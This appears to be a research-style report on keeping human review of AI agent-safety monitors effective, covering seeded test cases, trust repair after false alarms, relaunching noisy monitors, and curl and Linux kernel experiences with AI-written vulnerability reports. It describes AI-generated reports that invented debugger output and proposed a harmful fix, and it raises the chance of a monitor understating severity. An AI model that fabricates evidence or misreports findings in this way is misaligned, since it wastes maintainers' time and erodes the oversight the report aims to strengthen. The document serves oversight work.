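Airports use seeded cases on a large scale. Threat image projection is software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* explains that the screener then sees a message saying whether they caught or missed the added picture. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

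Buser analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years at one airport, along with 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the projected images were also more likely to catch the covert tests, which is good evidence that seeded cases measure a useful skill. But screeners caught an average of 79.5% of the covert tests, a smaller share than of the projected images, so a company's seeded cases may also overstate how well its reviewers perform.

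The airport data also show how many cases it takes to judge one person. Buser found that scores based on about 100 images per screener had a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication. She recommends at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, according to the standard formula for how reliability grows with test length, which fitted her data well. As screeners improved and their scores bunched near the top, the number of images needed for 0.7 rose from 92 to 205.

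A reviewer who sees three seeded cases a month would need almost three years to see 100. Most companies should therefore use seeded cases to judge a whole team's response to a monitor rather than to rank individuals.

Someone also has to collect and study the results. GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration make sure airports submit complete projection results and that it analyse them nationally.

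### How seeding goes wrong

Reviewers may recognise the tests. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well on the tests and still miss real weapons.

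Reviewers can similarly recognise a test case from details in agent logs, such as a customer who doesn't exist or an agent that the company retired last year. Altered copies of real incidents will probably be more convincing than invented ones. A company can check how convincing its test cases are by mixing them with real ones and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the tests. It should also replace some of the test cases regularly, as Buser advises airports to do, so that reviewers don't memorise them.

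Seeding also makes real problems seem more common. If a company adds 30 seeded cases to 1,000 flags of which 10 are right, the share that look right rises from 1% to 3.9%. That can change the behaviour the company is trying to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters and added trials that always contained one. In one experiment, the students' catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter used in most of the added trials. It rose from 66.9% to 69.9% for the letter that was seldom added, a change that was not statistically significant.

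Seeded cases can therefore be a remedy as well as a test, mainly for problems that resemble them. But they may also raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. Chen and Howe found less benefit when they added enough targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people read every image, this made participants readier to report a target, whether or not one was there, but did not clearly improve their sensitivity. Evans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by adding cases so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the mammograms.

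With 30 seeded cases and 10 real ones, three-quarters of the convincing flags would be tests, and a reviewer might treat an emergency as a drill. Spreading fewer seeded cases over a longer period reduces this risk. Reviewers should treat every case as real until the software marks it as a test, which it must do before anyone pauses an agent or calls a customer.

Finally, reviewers who discover secret tests by accident may feel tricked by the company and trust the monitor less. A sensible compromise is to tell reviewers that there will be tests but not which cases they are. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues had consented in writing, and learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. Tests need not cause resentment. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said that projected threats made their work more engaging. Penalising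 someone for missing one case out of three would be much harder to defend than the testing itself.

### Matching results to causes

A company can test directly for source discounting by showing the same seeded case under different monitors' names. If reviewers catch it less often under monitor A's name than under monitor B's, the name must be the reason. With about 32 cases under each name, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 60%.

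None of the studies of seeded cases or rare targets involved people reviewing an AI monitor's flags, so the patterns in the table are inferences, not established diagnoses. Several causes can also occur at once. Before blaming its reviewers, a company should check that the monitor's accuracy hasn't suddenly changed.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Reviewers dismiss most flags, often quickly, but an audit finds that the dismissed flags were false, and reviewers catch the seeded cases | Correct dismissal |
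| Reviewers seldom open the logs for one monitor's flags, and miss seeded cases under its name that they catch under another's | Distrust of that monitor, or a judgement that its flags aren't worth checking |
| Reviewers open fewer logs and miss more seeded cases from every monitor when the queue is long, but recover on quiet days | Overload |
| Reviewers spend less time on flags that look alike and miss seeded cases among them, but recover when the flags' appearance changes | Habituation |
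| Reviewers open the logs and can tell real cases from false ones, but have a high criterion for every monitor | Reluctance because real cases are rare |

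## Restoring trust after a period of false flags

A company should try to restore trust in a monitor only if reviewers now think worse of it than its record deserves. Usually the monitor has to improve first. If it hasn't, reviewers who start opening its flags again will miss fewer incidents but waste time on the same false alarms as before. They will probably soon give up again and be harder to persuade the next time. The exception is a monitor that was good enough all along but that some reviewers stopped trusting after an unlucky run of false flags. Those reviewers need to learn its true record.

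### How trust falls and returns

John Lee and Neville Moray studied recovery in their simulated pasteurisation plant, where people had distrusted only the faulty subsystem. Trust fell most right after a fault, with smaller effects later. It recovered gradually once a temporary fault ended. If the fault persisted, trust kept falling until people understood the fault and learned to work around it. In 1992, they described this with an equation in which trust depends on its previous level, how well the plant is running and whether a fault has occurred. Two years later, they reported that an equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how people used the automatic controls.

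Trust did not recover fully when the automation became more reliable. One possible reason is that people who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation worked, just as reviewers who stop opening flags can't see whether the flags are right. Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) found that trust held up better when automation started out reliable and then deteriorated than when it started out unreliable and then improved. A company that launches a noisy monitor and plans to fix it later may therefore find that reviewers still distrust it long after the fix.

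A single failure usually lowers trust more than a single success raises it. Guo and Yang (2020) built this difference into a version of the Beta model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Trust is still a ÷ (a + b), but each success adds one weight to a and each failure adds another, usually larger, weight to b. The weights differ from person to person.

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a weight of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose a reviewer with those weights starts at a = 80 and b = 20, which is 80% trust. The table compares this reviewer with one who gives successes and failures the same weight of 20.

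| | Trust if a failure weighs 50 | Trust if a failure weighs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After one false flag | 53% | 67% |
| Then 1 correct flag | 59% | 71% |
| Then 4 correct flags in all | 70% | 80% |
| Then 10 correct flags in all | 80% | 88% |

The first reviewer needs ten correct flags to make up for one false one. The second has no bias against failures but still needs four, because a failure is more informative to someone who expects success. In general:

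correct flags needed = (failure weight ÷ success weight) × trust ÷ (1 − trust)

At 50% trust, the first reviewer would need only 2.5 correct flags and the second only one. So even a fair-minded person would show some of the asymmetry between losing and regaining trust.

The unequal weights matter more in the long run. If half of a monitor's flags are right, the second reviewer's trust will eventually settle at 50%, but the first reviewer's will settle at 29%, however many flags they check. Trust of 29% still makes a ten-minute check worthwhile in the earlier examples, so a company may be able to get reviewers checking flags again even if they still underestimate the monitor.

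Guo and Yang fitted their trust model to ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones, which detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, failures had more weight than successes. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. Guo and Yang call such people disbelievers. If a review team includes some, better performance alone may not restore their trust.

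The model also assumes that the system's ability never changes, so it gives a false flag from before an update as much weight as one from after it. It further assumes that people learn immediately whether the system was right, but reviewers find out only if they open the log. How trust recovers after a temporary fault is poorly understood even in driving, where researchers have studied trust in automation closely. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, notes that the standard account predicts trust will return once the automation works again but doesn't specify how long this takes.

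### Rumours and explanations

In *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* (1995), Bliss, Dunn and Fuller used gossip to counteract the slower responses that false alarms cause. The gossip suggested that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was.

In the experiment, false gossip led participants to give the alarms more credit than they had earned. This is encouraging for a company with an improved monitor, because it suggests that people can change how they respond to alarms before they have seen a long run of correct ones. In a real workplace, though, participants would presumably have found out that the alarms were less reliable than they had heard, and the experiment doesn't show that the effect of gossip would last through weeks of experience.

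Explaining why a system makes mistakes can have a similar effect. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own verdict. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, students trusted and relied on it more.

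However, the explanation increased trust even when the aid didn't deserve it. An explanation can make an error seem less worrying without telling people how often it happens. For example, "The monitor mistakes test passwords for real ones" could describe an error that happens once a month or a hundred times a day. An explanation is more useful if it lets reviewers predict the remaining errors. Muir and Moray (1996) found that a small fault with unpredictable results could damage trust more than a large but constant one, so reviewers may put up with a monitor whose false alarms nearly all concern test passwords.

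People who manage disaster warnings also recommend explaining false alarms. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) writes that response to the next warning usually won't fall if the public understands why a false alarm happened. She distinguishes single false alarms from repeated ones, but suggests that information after the event can make people more willing to accept even repeated ones. However, the public usually hears about only a handful of false alarms, while a reviewer of AI warnings may see sixty in a week.

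How well an explanation restores trust also depends on why the violation happened. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error repaired every measured aspect of a partner's trustworthiness, while explaining a deliberate choice repaired only people's opinion of the partner's ability, not of its benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

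Many false flags occur because the company deliberately set a low threshold for flagging. If it later blames a technical fault, reviewers who learn the truth will have a new reason for distrust. The company would do better to admit the choice, explain what the extra flags were meant to catch, and report how many incidents they caught.

### Apologies, denials and promises

Most false flags are failures of competence, and an apology seems to suit these better than a denial. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites work by Sebo and colleagues in which an apology helped repair trust after people attributed a robot's error to incompetence. Kim and colleagues reported a related pattern in trust between people in 2004, with apologies working better after failures of competence and denials working better after accusations of dishonesty.

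Denying that a flag was false would be unwise, since reviewers can open the log and see that nothing was wrong. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that denial can be worse than not trying to repair trust at all. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation did.

Studies conflict on whether apologies restore trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which robots' apologies repaired trust and three in which they didn't. Researchers also disagree about what a robot should blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies in which the robot accepts responsibility are a dependable choice across different kinds of failure, but *When Robots Say No* cites a study in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation. Both results could be right, because the studies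 compared different alternatives. Either way, a company should give the true cause, which was an outside one when a vendor's upgrade disrupted MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator.

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert. They pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. The attempts had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood considered it too small to matter in practice. Apologies and explanations worked best.

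Trust is even harder to repair after repeated mistakes. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that kept making mistakes. The experiment had 240 participants, and none of the four strategies had fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people's opinions of the robot's ability and integrity never fully recovered.

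A reviewer who has seen sixty false flags is far beyond three strikes. But the result doesn't mean that trust is gone for good, because the robot never had a long period of reliable performance in which to earn it back. *When Robots Say No* similarly objects that there may not have been time to repair trust before the next violation. The experiment does suggest that an apology attached to every false flag would soon be useless, so a company should probably fix the monitor first and then apologise once.

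An apology from the monitor is unlikely to convince reviewers. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites evidence that apologies work better when people think a robot can feel emotion, and few reviewers would believe that of a program that flags log files. Giving the monitor a friendly personality may not help. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment in which people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than a machine-like one when each offered the same apology, denial or promise. An apology from the engineers who set the threshold seems more sensible, although none of these studies tested one.

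Promises are risky because the company may break them. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues included a robot that made a promise and then broke it. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that such a broken promise reduces trust more than simpler attempts at repair do.

A company can break a promise about a monitor's accuracy purely by chance. Suppose an improved monitor raises 20 flags a week, half of them right on average, and the company promises that at least half will be right every week. It will break that promise in about 41% of weeks. If it tells reviewers to expect between 6 and 14 correct flags out of 20, it will be right in about 96% of weeks.

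Compensation may restore trust better than words. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way to restore people's trust in a robot that had repeatedly broken it, and their willingness to collaborate with it. A company could compensate reviewers for the time they lost to false flags, for instance by assigning them fewer other cases while they try out the new version. This extension of the finding is untested, but it would also give reviewers time to check whether the monitor had improved.

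### Stated trust and actual behaviour

A reviewer who says they trust the monitor again may still close its flags without reading them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on AI systems that explain their reasoning, cites several studies in which people's stated trust did not reliably predict their behavior, so it also measured whether people spotted errors and agreed with the system's verdict.

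Many studies of trust in artificial agents measure only what people say. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed research on how an agent's almost-human appearance affects trust. It found 46 studies that relied only on self-reports and seven that measured decisions or actions. Five of those seven used hypothetical scenarios or static images instead of real interaction. Recent work on trust repair, which wasn't the subject of the review, has the same weakness.

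In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct its work than about its expressions. On information tasks, trust recovered more when the robot offered evidence that people could verify. People became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors.

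Some chatbot users also want better performance. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared people's preferences for routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies. After a hallucination, where the chatbot had made something up, researchers classed about 20% of responses as making trust depend on the AI's future performance, and about 18% as a loss of trust, now or in future.

A second AI that corrects mistakes may not restore trust in their source. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) examined advisers who sometimes erred while working with an AI assistant. Errors lowered trust, and the AI's help, whether proactive or reactive, did not significantly change the size of the drop. If the same is true of monitors, a company that adds a second model to catch false flags should run it before reviewers see the flags, rather than use it to annotate mistakes already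 in the queue.

These three studies mainly measured ratings, preferences and stated intentions. Behavioural evidence on repair is harder to find, though *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency in which the number of people who followed a robot out of a building depended on when it tried to repair trust. The older work on alarms and aids is more useful because Bliss and his co-authors measured responses to alarms, and Dzindolet and colleagues measured reliance. Both found that information could change behaviour even when the system's performance didn't justify the extra trust, so reviewers' renewed attention is poor evidence that a monitor has improved.

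### Relaunching an improved monitor

Putting this evidence together suggests four steps, none of which researchers have tested on people who review an AI monitor's flags.

| Step | Closest evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the cause of the false flags | Trust returns gradually after a temporary fault | Tested with other automation |
| Publish the monitor's record before and after the fix | Hearsay about a lower false-alarm rate restored responses to alarms | Tested only with false information |
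| Let reviewers check a sample | Trust in robots recovered more with evidence people could verify | Suggestive, mostly self-reports |
| Make the change visible | People generalise less between algorithms they believe have little in common | Not tested as a remedy |

The first step has the broadest support. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. The other steps help reviewers notice the improvement sooner than they would by chance.

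In the running example, the reviewer who saw 60 false flags before the update still expects only 1 flag in 62 to be right, although about half now are. They will resume ten-minute checks only if that estimate rises to 1 in 12, or about 8%. Suppose the company runs the updated monitor on past sessions, audits 200 of its flags and publishes the finding that half are right. Even if the reviewer counts each audited flag as only a tenth of a flag they had checked themselves, their estimate would rise to about 13%, enough to make checks worthwhile again.

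The same people should label the flags from both periods in the same way, so that the records can be compared. The company should also report any fall in the catch rate.

Reviewers who don't believe the company's figures can check a random sample of flags from the updated monitor themselves. Checking 20 flags would take 200 minutes, at ten minutes each. If ten were right, the expected precision would again be about 13%. There is a 98% chance that at least six would be right, which is enough for this reviewer. If the monitor hadn't improved, the sample would almost certainly show that too. For this to work, the company must set aside time for the checks and choose the flags at random. If it picks its most impressive catches, reviewers will learn only that the monitor is sometimes right.

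Reviewers who can see what has changed have a reason to treat old flags as less relevant. If the reviewer in the example gave each of the 60 old false flags a tenth of its original weight, they would expect 1 in 8 new flags to be right, which alone would be enough for them to start checking again. A dated note in the queue explaining what has changed could therefore be useful, provided it describes a real change.

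The company also needs to clear the backlog. Suppose 1,000 old flags are still waiting for review, and 10 of them are correct. If the updated monitor adds 20 flags, 10 of them correct, only about 2% of the flags in the queue are correct, so reviewers who open them at random would hardly notice the improvement. Running the updated monitor on the old sessions would remove most of the false flags, but somebody should check a sample of the flags it drops.

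A company could test the relaunch by starting with half of its reviewers and comparing how often each group opens flags and catches seeded cases. It would need about 93 flags per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the opening rate from 30% to 50%, and more if a few reviewers handled most of the flags. The comparison would be inexpensive and would provide the kind of behavioural evidence that the research lacks.

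### Giving the monitor a new name

Relaunching the monitor under a new name is the most visible change a company can make. This can be reasonable if the old reputation is out of date. Suppose engineers have replaced the model, rewritten the definition of a failure and raised precision from 1% to 50%. Keeping the old name would mislead reviewers, because they would expect as many false alarms as before.

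Renaming a monitor without changing how it works hides a reputation it deserves. Reviewers use that reputation to decide how to spend their time, and they lose time if it misleads them. They may also be blamed if they miss an incident while checking false flags.

The deception probably wouldn't last either. Suppose reviewers start with no opinion of the renamed monitor, which is still right less than 1% of the time. About 90% of them will find that their first 11 flags are all false and stop checking, having each wasted nearly two hours. They will also have learned that a new name is no evidence of a better monitor, so they may distrust the next one even if it is good. If they discover that the company renamed the old monitor to win back their trust, they will have to forgive a deliberate choice as well as a faulty product, and trust seems harder to repair after a deliberate choice than after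 an error.

None of these experiments renamed a system after it had failed, so the size of any benefit from renaming is unknown. The closest evidence is mixed. Distrust spread between simulated drones even when they looked different, which suggests a new label might achieve little. But people generalised less from one algorithm to another when they read that different contractors had trained them. A new name may therefore help mainly when reviewers believe the monitor itself is new.

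A company that renames a monitor after a period of false flags can test its own motives by asking whether the new name would still help restore trust if reviewers knew the monitor's history. It could announce that the new monitor replaces the old leak detector and give the precision of both, which should help if the improvement is real. If the plan depends on reviewers not connecting the two, the company is hiding something they would want to know.

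A version number is often a good compromise. From the name "Leak monitor 2", reviewers can see that something has changed and where the monitor came from. If only the password flags have improved, the company should relabel only those, since the rest still deserve their old reputation. It should also give each monitor a permanent internal identifier, so that auditors can follow its record when its name changes. Customers who buy monitors from a vendor don't control the names, but they can ask which earlier products a new one is based on and how accurate those were.

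## Deciding whether to keep, restrict or close a noisy source

If a company can't make a monitor accurate enough, it has to decide whether reviewers should keep reading the monitor's flags. Closing the monitor saves reviewers time, but the company then misses whatever the monitor would have caught and may never find out that a later version would have been good.

The best-documented comparison comes from curl, free software for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and many other devices. Outsiders report possible security flaws to the project, and many now use AI to find and describe them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has published figures on these reports for years, most recently in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

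### How AI-assisted reports lost and regained credibility

In April 2019, curl began paying bounties for confirmed vulnerabilities. Of the first 477 reports, about 15% described a real vulnerability, 19% an ordinary bug and 65% neither. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share describing real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed "AI slop", worthless AI-generated reports that people had not checked, but said the other reports had got worse too.

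Obvious AI slop can't explain most of the fall in the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that slop made up about 20% of submissions. Without those submissions, the share would have been about 6% instead of 5%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, and that they hid their use of it better.

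The convincing reports did the most damage. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes one from May 2025 that included fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, and attributed the flaw to a function that didn't exist in curl. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each. If every report took that long, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours per real vulnerability when 1 in 20 reports was valid, compared with roughly 10 to 80 at the earlier rate.

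Stenberg first tried milder measures. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people who sent slop, but they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, the project ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports. It still read the reports people sent, including those written with AI.

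By April, slop was no longer a problem. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and nearly all involved AI, but 15% to 16% of them were again real vulnerabilities. The project had returned to HackerOne in March, without the bounty.

The evidence suggests that something other than the end of the bounty improved the reports curl received. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg's early data, in February, suggested that ending it had made little difference. Other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, hadn't seen the same flood as curl in 2025, so money wasn't the whole cause of the flood. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they too were getting more and better reports. When somebody asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".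 That understates what curl had changed, but the other projects' experience supports his point about tooling.

Brockmeier reports that while the bad reports were arriving in large numbers, Stenberg and his colleagues used AI analysers to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. The label "AI reports" therefore covered both careful developers with specialised tools and strangers who pasted a chatbot's answer into a form, although people could easily treat them as one source.

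By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 in nearly seven years of the bounty. If the project had decided in 2025 to ignore anything written with AI, it could have missed most of the 81, at least until somebody found them another way.

Stenberg says many users still believe that curl suffers from invented reports, and some urge him to "ignore the slop". Some of them object to AI on ethical grounds, so a better record wouldn't change their minds. But the maintainers read every report and noticed within weeks that the reports had improved, while people who had only heard about them were apparently still judging them by the record from 2025.

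### What counts as a correct warning

In late October 2026, curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, an automated email announced 45 of them. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

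Whether this is a good record depends on what the scanner is supposed to find.

| What counts as correct | Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | Other reports, 2026 | First 477 bounty reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 11% | About 15% | 15% |
| Any real bug, including vulnerabilities | 91% | Nearly 60% | 35% |

The scanner is somewhat worse by the first standard than the people who send reports to curl, but much better by the second. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities.

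Even the first row isn't a fair comparison, because curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. If two of the 36 bugs would have qualified under the old rules, the scanner's rate would have been 15.6%, about the same as everyone else's. A company that compares a monitor's precision between two periods needs to judge both by the same standard.

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability is also partly a matter of opinion. A developer of systemd, which manages background services on many Linux computers, said in a discussion started by hanno (2026) that AI reports often described real bugs that weren't security issues. hanno replied that people also have difficulty telling the difference, because nobody can clearly define a vulnerability.

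Reviewers of AI agents will face similar disputes. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent tried to steal a password, and the log shows that the agent had carelessly printed it. Someone looking for malicious agents would call this a false alarm, but the engineer who has to change the password would not. If the company records only "right" or "wrong", it can't tell whether a monitor overstates the severity of real problems or reports problems that don't exist. If the problems are real, the company may only need to move the monitor's warnings to a less urgent queue.

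Precision also doesn't measure how serious the correct warnings are. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to find what Stenberg calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it, although a crash was more likely. The flaw was the third since 2021 that curl had rated "high", and the team released the next version two weeks early to fix it.

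Stenberg wrote in November that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. This is reasonable based on the November batch alone, since the team had to assess 45 reports to find five minor vulnerabilities. Counting the September flaw makes the scanner look far more valuable. But a named researcher sent that report with a complete demonstration of the attack, while the November batch arrived in an automated email. Some of the difference may be due to the person using the scanner.

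### The same change at the Linux kernel

Linux kernel maintainers describe a similar change. Willy Tarreau, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), said their security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. If the original two or three were all correct, only 20% to 30% of reports were correct at the worst point. By April 2026, the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, and most were correct.

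Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, said in an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." The kernel maintainers' accounts are impressions and rough counts, but they agree with curl's more careful figures.

Tarreau's team had to add maintainers to handle the better reports, and different people began to report the same bug on the same day. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the flood of reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports and explaining that somebody had already fixed the problem.

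The kernel team changed how people report bugs but kept accepting AI-assisted reports. It started writing down which threats it considers in scope, and asked reporters to copy in the maintainers of the affected code and include a first attempt at a fix. It also got funding for a full-time developer to help. Kroah-Hartman lists these changes in his slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, and warns that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time. He evidently thinks a source can be worth reading even if it isn't fully reliable.

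### Google's rule for unhelpful checks

Google has a formal rule for noisy sources. Its code-analysis platform, Tricorder, comments automatically on proposed code changes, and developers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" in response. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that if more than 10% of the clicks on an analyser's comments are "Not useful", the Tricorder team disables the analyser until its authors improve it. The team rarely had to disable one permanently. In several cases, it disabled an analyser only while the analyser's author removed or revised the noisiest checks.

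The rule measures whether developers find a comment useful, not whether it is correct. One check warned developers that they were misusing a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody complained that the check was mistaken, but it was right every time. The team reworded the warning and the complaints stopped. If the team had closed the check instead, it would have lost accurate warnings because of confusing wording.

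The rule still stands, though Google now calls it a general guideline. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Auto-Diagnose, a language model that explains why software tests have failed. Auto-Diagnose passed because 30 of the 517 clicks on its comments, or 5.8%, were "Not helpful".

That result depends heavily on whose clicks are counted. Code reviewers made 436 of the 517 clicks by asking for a fix. Code authors made the other 81, and 30 of those (37%) were negative. Ziftci and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to report bad experiences than good ones. A separate check supports the tool: experts found that it had correctly diagnosed 64 of 71 failures.

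Clicks are also rare. Auto-Diagnose received about one for every 430 comments, and the median rate across all findings on the platform was about half that. Clicks are a weak measure when people are discounting a source, because people who no longer read its comments won't complain about them, and the complaint rate could even improve as attention falls.

Google doesn't seem to treat 10% as a strict limit. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a language model that points out departures from Google's coding guidelines. Before launching it more widely, the team aimed for 80% of feedback to be positive, which would leave 20% negative. Sadowski and colleagues also say they first chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, although it seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies.

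A safety monitor shouldn't adopt Google's 10% limit, which would have closed curl's reports even in the good years, when 85% weren't vulnerabilities. Losing a check on coding style does Google little harm, and its tests and human reviewers may catch the problem anyway. The more useful parts of the rule are that each check has an owner who receives the complaints and that checks are normally switched off only temporarily.

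### What carries over to a safety monitor

A company has much more control over its monitor than curl has over the strangers who send it bug reports. It can change the threshold, rerun the monitor on old sessions or turn off one kind of flag, so it has less reason to close the source altogether. Closing it may also be riskier. If curl bans a reporter, somebody else will probably find the same flaw, as the duplicate reports sent to the kernel suggest, but a company that switches off its only monitor for data leaks may have nothing else checking for them.

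Payment matters less for a monitor. Curl's bounties ranged from $500 to $10,000 depending on severity, and Stenberg thought this was why people labeled every report critical. A model earns nothing by raising a flag, though a vendor that advertises how many threats its monitor finds may have a similar reason to exaggerate.

Safety flags from agent monitoring are harder to prove than vulnerability reports. Good vulnerability reports now usually include a script that maintainers can run to trigger the flaw, but an agent's log is rarely as conclusive. Better models may therefore raise the precision of vulnerability reports faster than that of safety flags.

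Delay also matters more for a monitor's alerts than for vulnerability reports. In July 2026, curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could recover. They were delighted with the result, and Stenberg knew of no harm from the pause, although he acknowledged that it was too early to be sure. A reporter who found a flaw in July could send it in August and curl could still fix it, whereas a company that ignored its monitor throughout July could no longer stop that month's data leaks.

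The lesson about volume probably carries over best. Suppose curl received 100 reports in some period of 2025, and 5 were real vulnerabilities. If the volume doubled and the rate rose to 15.5%, 31 of the 200 reports would be real. The team would have about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, and would still have to sort through more reports that weren't vulnerabilities (169 instead of 95). By May, according to *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), the maintainers were receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about his working hours. A company that improves its monitor should expect to need people who can act on the flags as well as people who read them.

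### When to restrict and when to close

Whether a source is worth its cost depends on what it finds that nothing else does:

value of keeping a source = (real cases only it finds × loss prevented per case) − (number of flags × cost of a check)

In an earlier example, monitor A raised 500 flags a month, of which five were right. At ten minutes each, checking the flags takes 83 hours. If no other monitor finds those five cases and each would take up 100 hours if missed, A saves a net 417 hours a month. It saves only 17 hours if other monitors already find four of the cases, and wastes 83 if they find all five.

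This assumes that reviewers check A's flags. If they have stopped, keeping the monitor may do harm, because managers will think somebody is watching for the problem. The company then has to improve the monitor, find someone to check its flags or close it.

Restricting a source is usually better than closing it if most of the noise comes from a few kinds of flag. Suppose 460 of A's flags concern passwords, of which one is correct, and 40 concern data leaks, of which four are correct. A leaked password takes 10 hours to fix and a data leak takes 100. Dropping the password flags saves 77 hours of checking but adds 10 hours of fixing. Closing the monitor saves 83 hours of checking but adds 410 hours of fixing.

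Restricting a noisy source worked well for AutoCommenter, an AI code-review tool. Only 54% of developers' feedback was positive at first, so Vijayvergiya and colleagues had 15 developers judge about 370 of its comments without seeing the original feedback. The judges identified 17 guidelines that produced unhelpful comments. Leaving these out would have raised positive feedback to 66%. After the team suppressed five more and rewrote the summaries of the most common guidelines, AutoCommenter reached its target of 80% positive feedback. The remaining guidelines still accounted for 68% of the relevant past comments by human reviewers.

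A company can also restrict who sees the flags. Google lets individual projects turn on checks that would be too noisy for everyone else, and sends some security and privacy findings only to specialists. It makes these choices for whole projects because, when each developer could choose their own settings, colleagues saw different problems and used the tools less. Since October, curl has asked for reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and handles only the most serious ones privately. Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity. An AI monitor might do so, and a company that copied this arrangement should therefore check a sample of the flags marked as minor.

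| What the company finds | Reasonable decision |
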